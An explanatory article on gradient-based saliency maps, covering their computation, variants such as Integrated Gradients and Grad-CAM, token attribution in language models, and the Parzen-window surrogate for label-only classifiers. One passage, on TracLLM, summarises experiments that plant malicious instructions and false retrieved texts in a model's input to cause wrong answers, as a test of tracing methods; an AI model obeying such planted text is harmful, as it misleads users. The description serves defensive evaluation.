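# Saliency maps from input gradients: how they are computed, the Parzen-window version, and whether they explain a classifier

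## What a gradient saliency map is meant to show

A gradient saliency map is a heatmap that scores each part of an input by how strongly a trained classifier's output responds to a small change in that part. For a photograph, the parts are pixels, and the map is an image of the same size that is bright where a small change to a pixel would change the output a lot. For a blood test, the parts are measurements. Researchers use these maps on classifiers that are too complicated to understand directly, especially deep neural networks.

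If a saliency map could show a radiologist that a cancer classifier responds to the tumour, and not to a mark in the corner of the scan, the radiologist would have some reason to trust the classifier. According to Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, people hope to use scores of this kind to find faults in a model or its data, discover new associations for science to test, and learn what to change in the world to get a better outcome. Most of the argument about saliency maps is over whether they can serve any of these purposes.

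The name causes some confusion because "saliency map" has another meaning in the study of vision. There, it marks the places in an image that draw people's eyes first, and researchers check it against eye-tracking recordings. A gradient saliency map describes a trained model and involves no human viewer, so it may highlight places where no person would look.

### The pieces, with a small example

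A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns a label. For example, a classifier could label an iris as one of two species, virginica or versicolor, from two features, petal length x₁ and petal width x₂, both in centimetres.

The classifier first computes h = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 8). The operation max(0, ·), called the rectifier or ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Image networks contain many of them. The classifier then produces a raw score, or logit, for each species, which is 2h for virginica and, for simplicity, a constant 1 for versicolor. The softmax turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. A flower with petals 5 cm long and 2 cm wide gives h = 1, logits of 2 and 1, and a probability of 0.73 for virginica.

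The gradient comes from nudging one feature while holding the other still, and asking how fast the output moves. For this flower the virginica logit rises at a rate of 2 per centimetre of length and 4 per centimetre of width. The pair (2, 4) is the input gradient. As a heatmap it has two cells, with width twice as bright as length. (Training a network also uses gradients, but there the data stay fixed and the network's internal numbers move. Here it is the other way round.)

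For a smaller flower, with a petal 4 cm long and 1.2 cm wide, the sum inside the rectifier is −1.6, so h is zero and stays zero under any small change to the inputs. The gradient is therefore (0, 0) and the map is blank, even though petal length and width are the classifier's only inputs. The blank map correctly shows that small changes would not affect the output, but it doesn't help explain why the classifier chose versicolor.

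### Why weights passed for importance

The argument for reading gradients as importance scores starts with a linear classifier, whose score is S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which brought gradient maps to large image networks, uses this as its motivating example. If each xᵢ is a pixel value, the size of its weight shows how much that pixel matters to the class, because it determines how much the score changes for a given change in the pixel. The derivative of S with respect to xᵢ is wᵢ for every input, so the gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights.

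A deep network has no single weight per pixel, so Simonyan and colleagues approximate it near a given image I₀ with a linear classifier. They use a first-order Taylor expansion, which gives a class score of approximately w·I + b, where w is the gradient of the score at I₀. They then read the weights w of this linear classifier. These weights differ from image to image, so each image has its own map.

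This reasoning has a gap even before a network is involved, because the sizes of weights can be compared fairly only when the features share a scale. If petal length is measured in millimetres instead of centimetres, its weight falls tenfold, though the flower and the decision are unchanged. Steppe (1994), in *Feature and Model Selection in Feedforward Neural Networks*, reports that an early weight-based score works only if the inputs have roughly the same range. Ages, incomes and blood counts don't meet this condition by default, but pixels more or less do, which may be one reason the reading felt so natural for images.

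### Sensitivity, contribution and association

People tend to use one heatmap to answer three different questions. The first is how the output would change if a feature changed slightly, which is called sensitivity and is what the gradient measures. The second is how much of the output comes from that feature, which is its contribution. The third is whether the feature is related to the label in the world, as fever is related to flu, which is association.

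Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use an investment example to distinguish sensitivity from contribution. A linear model predicts an investor's capital in ten years as C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums put into two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar in x₂ adds nearly ten times as much capital as an extra dollar in x₁. But if the investor has put $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂, then x₁ supplies $105,000 of the final $115,000 and x₂ only $10,000. So x₂ ranks higher by sensitivity and x₁ ranks higher by contribution. Both rankings are correct, and the difference can't be due to the complexity of a neural network, because the model is linear.

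The same gap appears with images. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a car detector's gradient shows what would make the image more or less a car, when the more basic question is what makes it a car. They show that the squared entries of the gradient sum to its squared length, which measures how steep the output is at that point rather than how large it is.

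One fix, called gradient times input, is to multiply each gradient entry by the feature's own value, as in the investment example. Montavon and colleagues show that for networks of rectifiers without constant terms, these products add up exactly to the output. Constant terms break this equality. In the iris example, the products for the larger flower are 2 × 5 = 10 and 4 × 2 = 8, which add up to 18, but the logit is 2. The missing −16 comes from the constant −8, which is doubled on its way to the logit, and the arithmetic gives no basis for assigning it to either feature.

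Measuring a feature's contribution also requires a reference point. The figure of $105,000 is a contribution relative to investing nothing, which is a sensible comparison for money. Zero makes less sense as a reference for petal length, and setting a pixel to zero can make it black rather than missing. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey attribution methods, which give each feature a score for its part in one prediction, and conclude that none is free of assumptions. The choice of reference point is one that users rarely see. The plain gradient has the advantage of needing no reference point, but only because it measures sensitivity rather than contribution.

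A feature can have a nonzero gradient without being associated with the class. Haufe and colleagues imagine a disease whose prevalence is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good classifier may correct for age when judging the reading. Age then gets a weight, and therefore a gradient, even though it is unrelated to the disease. Such a feature is called a suppressor variable. The gradient correctly shows that the classifier is sensitive to age, because changing age while keeping blood pressure fixed changes the output. But a doctor would be wrong to conclude from the bright cell for age that older patients are at greater risk.

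An auditor cannot conclude from a high score on sex or race that a hiring model uses that attribute to predict who will do well. As Haufe and colleagues observe, the model may be using the attribute to remove its influence from other features. Even a real association between a feature and the outcome would not justify acting on the feature. If a genetic condition causes a symptom, treating the symptom can change a classifier's output without changing the condition.

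A defender of gradient maps can reply that they were only meant to describe the model, and that facts about the disease or the job market need other tools. I think no map of the model alone could settle such facts, so the reply is fair, but accepting it means giving up most of the uses people had in mind when they asked for the map.

### Faithful and plausible

If an explanation is meant only to describe the model, the usual word for an accurate one is "faithful". In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful when it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible when it convinces people. A saliency map is therefore faithful if its scores reflect what the classifier relies on, whether or not the picture looks sensible.

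An explanation can easily be convincing without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words whenever a text model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People who use it would make better decisions, because they would trust the model more when the highlights looked reasonable. But every highlight would misrepresent how the model reached its prediction. The worst case they give is a judge who relies on a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

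They conclude from this that human opinion should play no part in testing whether an explanation is faithful. If people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. This rule is hard to follow, since a heatmap that highlights the dog in a picture of a dog is very persuasive. Ancona and colleagues warn that people favour the method whose maps match their expectations, and so penalise a method that correctly shows the network responding to something odd.

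Whether the plain gradient is faithful depends partly on what "relies on" means. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, hold that an explanation taken directly from the gradient of a model's prediction follows the model precisely, by definition. They are right about small changes to the input, and no experiment could show otherwise. But the blank map for the small iris also follows its model precisely, and it would be odd to say that the classifier relies on neither length nor width. The dispute is therefore over how much we can learn about the decision as a whole from the effects of tiny changes.

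Faithfulness is probably better judged by degree than with a yes or no. One number per feature cannot capture every way in which features act together, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simpler than the model must fail on some inputs, so a determined critic will always find a counterexample. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, on which tasks and for which inputs. How to measure this is still an open problem, according to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), because researchers cannot directly observe the model's decision process and rely on indirect tests with differing assumptions.

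### Where the method came from

In the early 1990s, before deep learning, engineers were differentiating small neural networks to find out which inputs mattered. Steppe reviews several of their schemes as measures of feature "saliency". Dennis Ruck's score added up the absolute values of the derivatives over many sampled inputs, so that positive and negative effects would not cancel. Guo and Uhrig averaged absolute derivatives over their data to find which variables most affected the heat rate of a nuclear power plant. These scores ranked features for a whole dataset, often to help discard the weak ones. The phrase "saliency map" was in use for neural networks by the mid-1990s, but with another meaning. *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps* (Mørch, Kjems and colleagues, 1995) mapped each point of a brain scan by how much a network's training error would grow if that point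 were removed from the input.

Baehrens and colleagues asked which features matter for a single prediction rather than across a whole dataset, in a 2009 preprint that became a journal paper in 2010. Their "explanation vector" is the gradient of a class probability at one input, with the signs kept. They show why it is needed using points inside and outside a triangle. Both coordinates matter equally over the whole dataset, but near two of the triangle's edges the class depends almost entirely on one coordinate, which an overall ranking hides. They also gave a way to estimate the vector for classifiers that return only labels. Simonyan and colleagues, who cite that work as a similar technique, differentiated the logit of an image network instead and displayed the magnitudes as a picture. They expected the brightest pixels to lie on the object itself, but this was a guess about the photograph's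 contents, because the gradient measures the network's sensitivity.

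## Computing the map and ranking features

Saliency maps take little compute because they use backpropagation, the same algorithm used to train networks. In training, backpropagation computes the derivative of the network's error with respect to every weight in one pass from the output back towards the input. Simonyan and colleagues start this pass from a class score instead of the error and continue it to the pixels, which gives the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel.

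### The procedure

For an image I₀ and a trained network, the steps are:

1. Run the image forward through the network, and store which rectifiers are on.
2. Pick a class c and take its logit S_c. Simonyan and colleagues used the highest-scoring class for the maps they published, but any class will do.
3. Run one backward pass from S_c to the input, with the weights fixed. This gives w, a list of the derivatives of S_c with respect to every number in the input.
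4. Replace each entry of w with its absolute value.
5. A colour pixel has three entries, for red, green and blue. Keep the largest as the pixel's score.
6. Sort the pixels by score to get a ranking, or display the scores as brightness to get a heatmap.

The number of passes through the network needed to compute the gradient doesn't depend on the number of features. Changing each input slightly in turn and rerunning the network would give nearly the same values, but a 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 inputs and would need as many forward passes. Ancona and colleagues note that methods that alter the input piece by piece can take hours on a single image.

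*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) adds up each pixel's three colour scores instead of taking the largest, which can change the ranking. A pixel with scores of 5, 0 and 0 ranks above one with 3, 3 and 3 if the largest score is used, but below it if the scores are summed (5 against 9). A few pixels usually have much larger gradients than the rest, so on an ordinary brightness scale most of the map looks almost black. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) therefore caps the scores at the 99th percentile, which affects only how the map looks.

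### Why the derivative gives a ranking

The justification is the first-order Taylor expansion. Close to I₀, the logit is approximately

S_c(I) ≈ S_c(I₀) + w · (I − I₀),

where w is the derivative from step 3. This is the linear classifier w · I + b from the previous section, with b = S_c(I₀) − w · I₀.

Adding a small amount δ to pixel i alone changes the logit by about wᵢδ. For the same δ, the pixel with the largest |wᵢ| changes the logit the most, so sorting by |wᵢ| ranks the pixels by their effect. Changing the logit by a fixed amount t requires changing pixel i by about t/wᵢ, so the brightest pixels in the map need the smallest change.

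The derivation applies to small changes of equal size. Deleting a feature is usually a large change, so the expansion may not predict its effect accurately. The problem of units from the previous section also affects the ranking.

### A network worked by hand

Take a network with two inputs and two rectifiers:

f = 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1).

The function f = 3A + B combines two rectifiers, A = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and B = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1). At the input (1, 0.5), A is 0.5, B is 1, and the output is 2.5.

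The backward pass starts with 1 at the output and multiplies it by the weights, so a signal of 3 reaches A and a signal of 1 reaches B. A rectifier passes the signal unchanged if its input was positive in the forward pass, and replaces it with zero otherwise. Both inputs were positive here, so both signals pass. A sends 3 to x₁ and −3 to x₂, and B sends 1 to x₁ and 2 to x₂. Adding the signals at each input gives the gradient, (4, −1). The map's scores are the absolute values, 4 and 1, so x₁ ranks first. x₂ scores low even though it feeds both rectifiers, because its effects through A and B, −3 and 2, nearly cancel.

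The Taylor approximation at this point is 4x₁ − x₂ − 1. If x₁ rises to 1.1, the approximation and the network agree exactly at 2.9 because no rectifier has switched. If x₁ instead falls to 0.3, the approximation gives −0.3 but the network gives 0.3, because A has turned off.

The ranking depends on the input. At (0.5, 1), A is off and B is on, so the gradient is (1, 2) and x₂ ranks first. At (0.2, 0.3), both rectifiers are off, so the output and gradient are zero and the blank map gives no ranking. To rank the features for a whole dataset, one can average the gradient magnitudes over its inputs, as the engineers of the 1990s did. Over these three inputs, the averages are about 1.7 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so x₁ ranks first overall even though it ranks first in only one of the three maps.

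Many image networks also contain max-pooling layers, which divide a grid of values into small blocks and keep only the largest value in each. If a block holds 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, the layer outputs 0.9, and a small change to the other three has no effect. The backward pass therefore sends the whole signal to the position of the 0.9 and zero to the rest. A convolutional layer, which slides one small set of weights across the image, sends the signal back through the same weights, flipped.

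The gradient for a pixel is a sum over the open routes from that pixel to the logit, with each route contributing the product of its weights. The image determines which routes are open, so each image has its own map even though the weights stay the same.

### Probabilities and signs

Step 2 takes the logit, but one could also start the backward pass from the class probability P_c, as Baehrens and colleagues did. By the chain rule, the derivative is then

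∂P_c/∂xᵢ = P_c × (∂S_c/∂xᵢ − Σₖ Pₖ ∂Sₖ/∂xᵢ).

The sum runs over all classes. A feature's score now depends on how much more it raises the logit of class c than it raises the logits on average.

When the network is nearly certain, the average is almost the same as the term for class c, so their difference shrinks towards zero and the whole map fades. For the larger iris in the previous section, with a probability of 0.73, the gradient of (2, 4) becomes about (0.39, 0.79). The feature ranking stays the same in this example because the rival class has a constant logit.

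The ranking can change if the other classes have different logits. Suppose f is the logit of one class in the hand-worked network, and a second class has the logit 4x₁. At (1, 0.5), x₁ raises both logits at the same rate, so it has no effect on the probability, and x₂ ranks first. Shrikumar and colleagues note that, in general, a feature with equal weight in every class cancels out in the softmax.

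Simonyan and colleagues preferred the logit because lowering the scores of other classes is enough to raise a class's probability. They gave this reason for a different technique, generating an artificial image that scores as high as possible for a class, where using probabilities produced less clear images. The argument also applies to saliency maps, but it depends on the question. If someone asks why a network chose "husky" rather than "wolf", the score for "wolf" matters too. The gradient of the difference between the two logits answers that question and does not shrink just because the network is confident.

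The absolute value in step 4 is also optional. The signed gradient (4, −1) shows that raising x₂ would lower the output, which the magnitudes 4 and 1 don't show. Ancona and colleagues left the saliency map out of their comparison of methods because it cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Smilkov and colleagues found that the better choice depends on the data. In a standard set of handwritten digits the strokes are always white, so a positive gradient has a consistent meaning. In photographs the sign can depend on the background, since a dark ball on a bright background gives a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background gives a positive one. They got clearer pictures from photographs with absolute values. Blood tests are more like the digits, so there seems to be little reason to discard the sign for them.

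### The 2013 localisation test

Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps in a public competition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The localisation task was to name the object in each photograph and draw a box around it, with five guesses allowed. A photograph counted as an error if no guess had both the right class and a box in roughly the right place. Simonyan and colleagues' network had learned only from image labels, unlike the winning entry, which had learned from boxes drawn by people. Any information about location therefore had to come from the saliency map.

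To turn a map into a box, they sampled the object's colours from pixels above the 95th percentile of saliency and the background's colours from pixels below the 30th. A standard segmentation algorithm then used these colours to divide the whole photograph into object and background, and they drew the box around the largest connected patch of object. They added the colour step because a map might highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, and a box around that part would be too small.

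The error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. Simonyan and colleagues' entry from the previous year, which was trained on bounding boxes, had an error of 50.0% on the same dataset. An error of 46.4% is good for a method with no training in localisation, especially as wrong labels also count as errors. The correct class was missing from the network's top five predictions for 17.7% of the validation images.

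The test measures whether the map helps to find the object, not whether the map is faithful. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and the box would be wrong. A poor map can also lead to a correct box, because the colour segmentation may recover the whole object from a few bright pixels in the right place.

### Five variants and what they were meant to fix

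Researchers soon proposed changes to the plain gradient, each aimed at a particular defect.

**Gradient times input** gives feature i the score xᵢ · ∂S_c/∂xᵢ. The previous section introduced it as a measure of contribution, but Shrikumar and colleagues presented it as a way to make blurry, scattered saliency maps look better. The product is a Taylor estimate of how far the logit would fall if the feature were set to zero. In the hand-worked network at (1, 0.5), the products are 4 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂. Setting x₂ to zero raises the output by 0.5, as estimated. Setting x₁ to zero lowers it by only 2.5, not 4, because A switches off halfway.

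The maps are sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues point out that the sharpness may come from the photograph's own edges, which show through after the multiplication. A pixel with value zero also scores zero whatever its gradient, so if black is coded as zero, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

**Integrated Gradients** addresses saturation, where a feature has already had its effect and the output has gone flat, so that the gradient at the input is zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, average the gradient along a straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x:

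IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S_c(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The scores add up exactly to S_c(x) − S_c(x′). In the hand-worked network, with (0, 0) as the reference and (1, 0.5) as the input, rectifier A is on along the whole line between them and B is on only along the second half. The average gradient is therefore (3, −3) plus half of (1, 2), or (3.5, −2). Multiplying by the input gives scores of 3.5 and −1, which add up to the output of 2.5.

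The scores depend heavily on the reference. For the input (0.2, 0.3), whose saliency map was blank, the reference (0, 0) gives another blank map, because both rectifiers are off along the whole line. With (1, 0.5) as the reference, the scores are about −2.67 and 0.17, which together account for the output's fall from 2.5 at the reference to zero at the input. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the reference for photographs and an all-zero vector for text. The straight line is also a choice. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that scores computed along other paths have the same total. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line, each of which needs its own gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the scores add up to the change in output, and using more points if they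 don't.

**SmoothGrad** is a remedy for speckle. Raw gradient maps of photographs are full of bright dots that seem to have no connection with the object. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that these come from rapid jumps in the gradient. They moved a photograph along a path so short that its two ends look identical to a person, and the derivatives for a single pixel swung widely along the way. Their method adds random noise εₖ to the image n times and averages the maps M_c:

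SmoothGrad = (1/n) Σₖ M_c(x + εₖ).

Noise with a spread of 10–20% of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference. In the hand-worked network, the map at (0.2, 0.3) would no longer be blank, because a little noise would switch A on in some of the copies.

Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye because they had no ground truth to compare them with. They also admitted that the speckle could faithfully describe a network that relies on scattered pixels. If so, the smoother map would be easier to look at but less accurate.

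**Guided backpropagation** changes the rule at the rectifiers. It grew out of the "deconvnet", a method from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) for showing which patterns in an image activate a given unit. The deconvnet sends a signal backwards and keeps only positive signals at each rectifier, whether or not the rectifier was on in the forward pass. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, found that this gave no recognisable picture for the higher layers of a network without max-pooling. They combined it with the ordinary rule. If z is the rectifier's input in the forward pass and R is the signal arriving from above, the rectifier passes back

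R if z > 0 and R > 0, and 0 otherwise.

This removes the influence of units that would lower the score. It changes nothing in the hand-worked network, because the signals reaching A and B are both positive. If the weight on A were −3 instead of 3, the true gradient at (1, 0.5) would be (−2, 5), but guided backpropagation would drop the negative signal and return (1, 2). The sign for x₁ would then be wrong, because raising x₁ would lower the output. Springenberg and colleagues wanted a sharper picture and got one, but they state that the result isn't a true gradient, so the Taylor argument no longer supports reading it as sensitivity.

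**Grad-CAM** deals with maps that barely depend on the class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, show a photograph of a cat and a dog for which the guided backpropagation maps for "cat" and "dog" are almost identical. Their method stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a stack of coarse grids, each recording how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Write Aᵏ for grid k and Z for its number of cells. The weight of the grid is its average gradient, and the map is a weighted sum of the grids with the negative values removed:

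αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S_c/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, and map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grids were 14 by 14, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels square. The map can separate the cat from the dog, but it is too coarse to show whether the stripes or the ears mattered. On a later set of ImageNet photographs and with a newer network, they measured a localisation error of 46.41% for Grad-CAM and 51.46% for the plain gradient. The Grad-CAM figure is close to the 46.4% from 2013 only by coincidence, since the network and the photographs were different, but both tests measure how well a method finds objects.

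### Scores for words in language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tokens are discrete, so a token can't be changed by a small amount, and there is no gradient with respect to it. But the model first replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers, and everything after that is differentiable. The backward pass therefore stops at the embeddings. It usually starts from the logit or log-probability of the token the model is about to produce. For an answer of several tokens, one can add up their log-probabilities.

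Each input token now has a vector of derivatives, which has to be reduced to one number. Three common ways to do this are the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values), and the dot product of the gradient with the embedding. They can rank tokens differently, as in this example of two invented tokens with two-number embeddings.

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | L1 norm | L2 norm | Dot product |
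|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | (2, 1) | (3, −4) | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| "car" | (1, 0.1) | (0, 6) | 6 | 6 | 0.6 |

"Car" ranks first by the L2 norm, and "red" ranks first by the other two. The L2 norm is the most that the output could change, per unit of distance, if the embedding moved a short way in any direction. The dot product is gradient times input, summed over the entries of the embedding. It keeps its sign and estimates the effect of replacing the embedding with zeros. *ABLE* (2026) uses the dot product, partly because it needs only one forward and one backward pass per sample.

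Researchers score a longer piece of text by combining the scores of its tokens. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages them over each sentence, and others add them up. Adding favours long passages, while averaging can give a low score to a passage with one decisive word and many unimportant ones.

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) uses the L2 norm. Its "Semantic Scope" is the plain gradient of one token's logit. In one example, it traces a model's prediction of "liberal" to "Columbia" earlier in the sentence, and "conservative" to "the South". Two other versions replace the logit with a different target. The "Temperature Scope" measures what affects the model's confidence, and the "Fisher Scope" measures what affects the whole set of next-token probabilities, using the direction in the model's final layer to which those probabilities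 are most sensitive.

They tested the methods on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, using two tasks: predicting the last word of a passage, and translating from German to English. For each of 1,000 passages, they blanked out the 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with the highest scores and measured how far the log-probability of the correct token fell. On the smallest LLaMA model and the last-word task, the combined fall was 1.30 for the plain gradient, 1.28 for gradient times input, 1.19 for Integrated Gradients and 0.26 for tokens chosen at random. Across all twelve pairs of model and task, the fall for the plain gradient was three to six times the fall for random tokens. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding brought no consistent gain, since it gave better results in six pairs and worse results in the other six. The best of the three Scopes was significantly better than the best older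 method in ten of the twelve pairs, usually by a small margin. The best Scope was usually the Temperature or the Fisher Scope, although neither uses the correct token to compute its scores.

The gradient did badly in a test on much longer inputs, despite these promising results on text. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) planted malicious text in a model's input and tested how well each method found the passages that had caused a wrong answer. The gradient score for a passage was the sum of the L1 norms at its tokens. In one experiment, the inputs were documents averaging more than 10,000 words, cut into 100-word passages, with a malicious instruction inserted in five places. Only 5–8% of the passages that the gradient ranked in the top five were malicious. The paper's own method, which removes and restores groups of passages to narrow down the search, reached 94–98%.

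In another experiment, the model answered each question from 50 retrieved texts, and the attacker had planted five false texts per question. The gradient scored 11%, 13% and 33% on three datasets, against 78–89% for TracLLM. If all five false texts were among the 50, picking at random would score 10%, so the gradient was hardly better than guessing on two of the datasets.

The gradient took about 7 to 11 seconds per long document, while TracLLM took 6 to 11 minutes. A much simpler method gives the model one passage at a time and measures how likely the wrong answer becomes. It took 4 to 5 seconds and also reached 94–98%, so speed is not a reason to choose the gradient here. The simpler method does less well when two passages cause the answer only in combination.

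Wang and colleagues suspect that the gradient at each token becomes noisy in long inputs. The Taylor expansion also suggests that a gradient may poorly estimate the effect of a large change. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) proves that when a gradient alone is used to estimate the effect of restoring masked tokens, the error is at most half the model's curvature times the squared length of the change in the embeddings. This bound is tiny for a slight change, but removing an entire passage changes a hundred or more embeddings at once, and the bound is then too large to guarantee much accuracy. The two studies also differ in their tasks and in how they turned gradients into scores, so input length may not be the whole explanation.

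Computing the gradient also requires the model's weights. OpenAI keeps the weights of GPT-4o-mini private, so nobody outside the company can run a backward pass through that model. Wang and colleagues could still run TracLLM on it by comparing the wording of its outputs.

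## Explaining a classifier that returns only labels: the Parzen-window method

The procedure in the previous section needs an output that changes smoothly with the input, and some classifiers don't have one. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples, finds the few closest to a new input, and returns the label that most of them have. A small change to the input usually leaves the neighbours unchanged, so the label stays the same and the gradient is zero. Where the label changes, it changes abruptly, so the gradient doesn't exist there.

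Baehrens and colleagues wanted a method that would work for any classifier, including one that returns only labels. They built a second classifier, called a surrogate, that approximates the first and has a gradient, and they differentiated the surrogate. The method takes little computation and its formula is short, but most doubts about it arise because the resulting explanation describes the surrogate rather than the original classifier.

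### Scores that slope the wrong way

A support vector machine computes a number before it returns a label, so one could try differentiating that number. In its common form, the machine centers a bump-shaped function on each of its support vectors, which are a subset of the training examples. It adds the bumps of one class, subtracts those of the other, adds a constant, and uses the sign of the total to choose the label.

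Suppose there are two training examples, one of class A at 0 and one of class B at 2, each with a Gaussian bump of width 1. With equal weights and no constant, the score for class B is

f(x) = exp(−(x − 2)²/2) − exp(−x²/2).

At x = 4 the score is 0.135, so the label is B, and the slope is −0.27. The slope is negative because both bumps fall towards zero far from the data, and at 4 the A bump is already close to zero while the B bump is still falling. Read as an explanation, the slope means that a larger x would make the input less of a B, even though 4 is already on B's side and increasing x moves the input further from A.

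John Platt's method, a standard way to turn the score into a probability, passes it through an S-shaped curve. This doesn't help here because the probability always rises with the score, so it slopes the same wrong way. Gaussian process classifiers, which output probabilities directly, have a milder form of the same fault. Far from the data their probability drifts back to 0.5, and the gradient at the edge of the data can point away from the other class. Baehrens and colleagues reply that the gradients there are too short to matter.

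The fault seems to be serious for support vector machines. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods of ranking an input's features, using support vector machines trained on 11 datasets. (Klaus-Robert Müller is an author of both this paper and the 2010 one.) The test was to remove features from the top of each ranking and record how soon the label changed. The squared gradient of the raw score came last on nine datasets and first on one.

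### What the surrogate is meant to estimate

Baehrens and colleagues start from an ideal. If one knew the true probability of every class at every input, the best possible classifier would always pick the most probable class. Statisticians call this the Bayes classifier, written g*. Its explanation vector at an input x₀ is

ζ(x₀) = ∂/∂x P(Y ≠ g*(x₀) | X = x), taken at x = x₀,

which is the gradient of the probability that the true class is something other than the label given. A positive entry means that raising the feature would make the present label less likely, so the vector points towards the way out of the class. The signs are the reverse of those for the class probability in the previous section, and the magnitudes are the same.

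The surrogate supplies class probabilities when a classifier returns only labels. It is unnecessary when the model provides its own probabilities, as in Baehrens and colleagues' largest experiment, on chemicals that cause mutations.

### Building the surrogate

Call the classifier to be explained g. The method has five steps:

1. Take a set of inputs x₁, …, xₙ and let g label each one.
2. Place a Gaussian window on every point. Its height at x is k(x − xᵢ) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²), where σ is the window width.
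3. To get the probability of class c at x, add up the heights of the windows on the points that g put in class c, and divide by the total height of all the windows.
4. Choose the σ for which the surrogate's labels disagree with g's on the fewest test points.
5. Differentiate the surrogate's probability at the input of interest.

The points can be unlabelled, because the classifier labels them itself. The explanation doesn't use human labels, even if the classifier was trained on thousands of them. A wrong label from the classifier is as useful as a right one, because the aim is to find out what the classifier does. Baehrens and colleagues point out that their method can therefore explain the decisions of a classifier with a high error rate.

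The sum of the windows in one class is a Parzen-window estimate of how densely that class's points lie around x. A class is probable where its points are dense compared with those of the other classes. Baehrens and colleagues mention a Gaussian process and logistic regression as alternative surrogates. With two classes, logistic regression would give a gradient in the same direction everywhere, so it would not be useful for explaining individual decisions.

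### The formula

Let z be the input to be explained, and write kᵢ for k(z − xᵢ). Let "same" stand for the points that g gives the same label as z, and "other" for the rest. The estimated explanation vector is

ζ̂(z) = [ (Σ_other kᵢ)(Σ_same kᵢ(z − xᵢ)) − (Σ_other kᵢ(z − xᵢ))(Σ_same kᵢ) ] / [ σ² (Σ_all kᵢ)² ].

This follows from applying the quotient rule to the ratio in step 3, using the derivative of a Gaussian window, which is the window times −(z − xᵢ)/σ². The label of z comes from g, not from the surrogate, so the vector always points away from the class that g assigned to z.

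The formula is easier to read after some rearranging. Let p be the surrogate's probability that z belongs to another class. Let m_same be the average of the same-class points, weighted by their window heights at z, and let m_other be the same kind of average for the other points. Then

ζ̂(z) = p(1 − p)(m_other − m_same)/σ².

The explanation vector therefore points from the local average of the input's own class to the local average of the others. A feature gets a high score if the two averages differ a lot on it. The factor p(1 − p)/σ² scales every feature equally, so it doesn't affect their ranking. It shrinks towards zero as the surrogate's probability p approaches 0 or 1, just as the gradient of a softmax probability does near those values.

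### Two points, three widths

The two examples from before can serve as the labelled points, with class A at 0 and class B at 2. The input whose label we want to explain is at 0.5, which g calls A. With σ = 1, the A window has height exp(−0.125) = 0.882 at the input and the B window has height exp(−1.125) = 0.325, so the probability of B is 0.325/(0.882 + 0.325) = 0.269. Each class has only one point, so its average is that point, and the slope of the probability is 0.269 × 0.731 × 2 = 0.393. The slope is positive, as it should be, because moving right brings the input closer to the B point.

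The slope also has the right sign at x = 4, where the support vector machine's score was misleading. The probability of B there is 0.998 and is still rising, with a slope of 0.005. Both windows have very small values at that distance, but the probability depends on their ratio, which keeps shifting toward B.

Changing the width changes the slope at 0.5 enormously:

| Window width | Probability of B | Slope |
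|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0000001 | 0.000004 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.393 |
| 3 | 0.472 | 0.055 |

With a width of 0.25, the input is two widths from A and six from B. The B window is almost zero there, so the surrogate gives A a probability close to 1, and a small move in the input barely changes it. With a width of 3, both windows are nearly level across the whole region, so their relative heights change little when the input moves.

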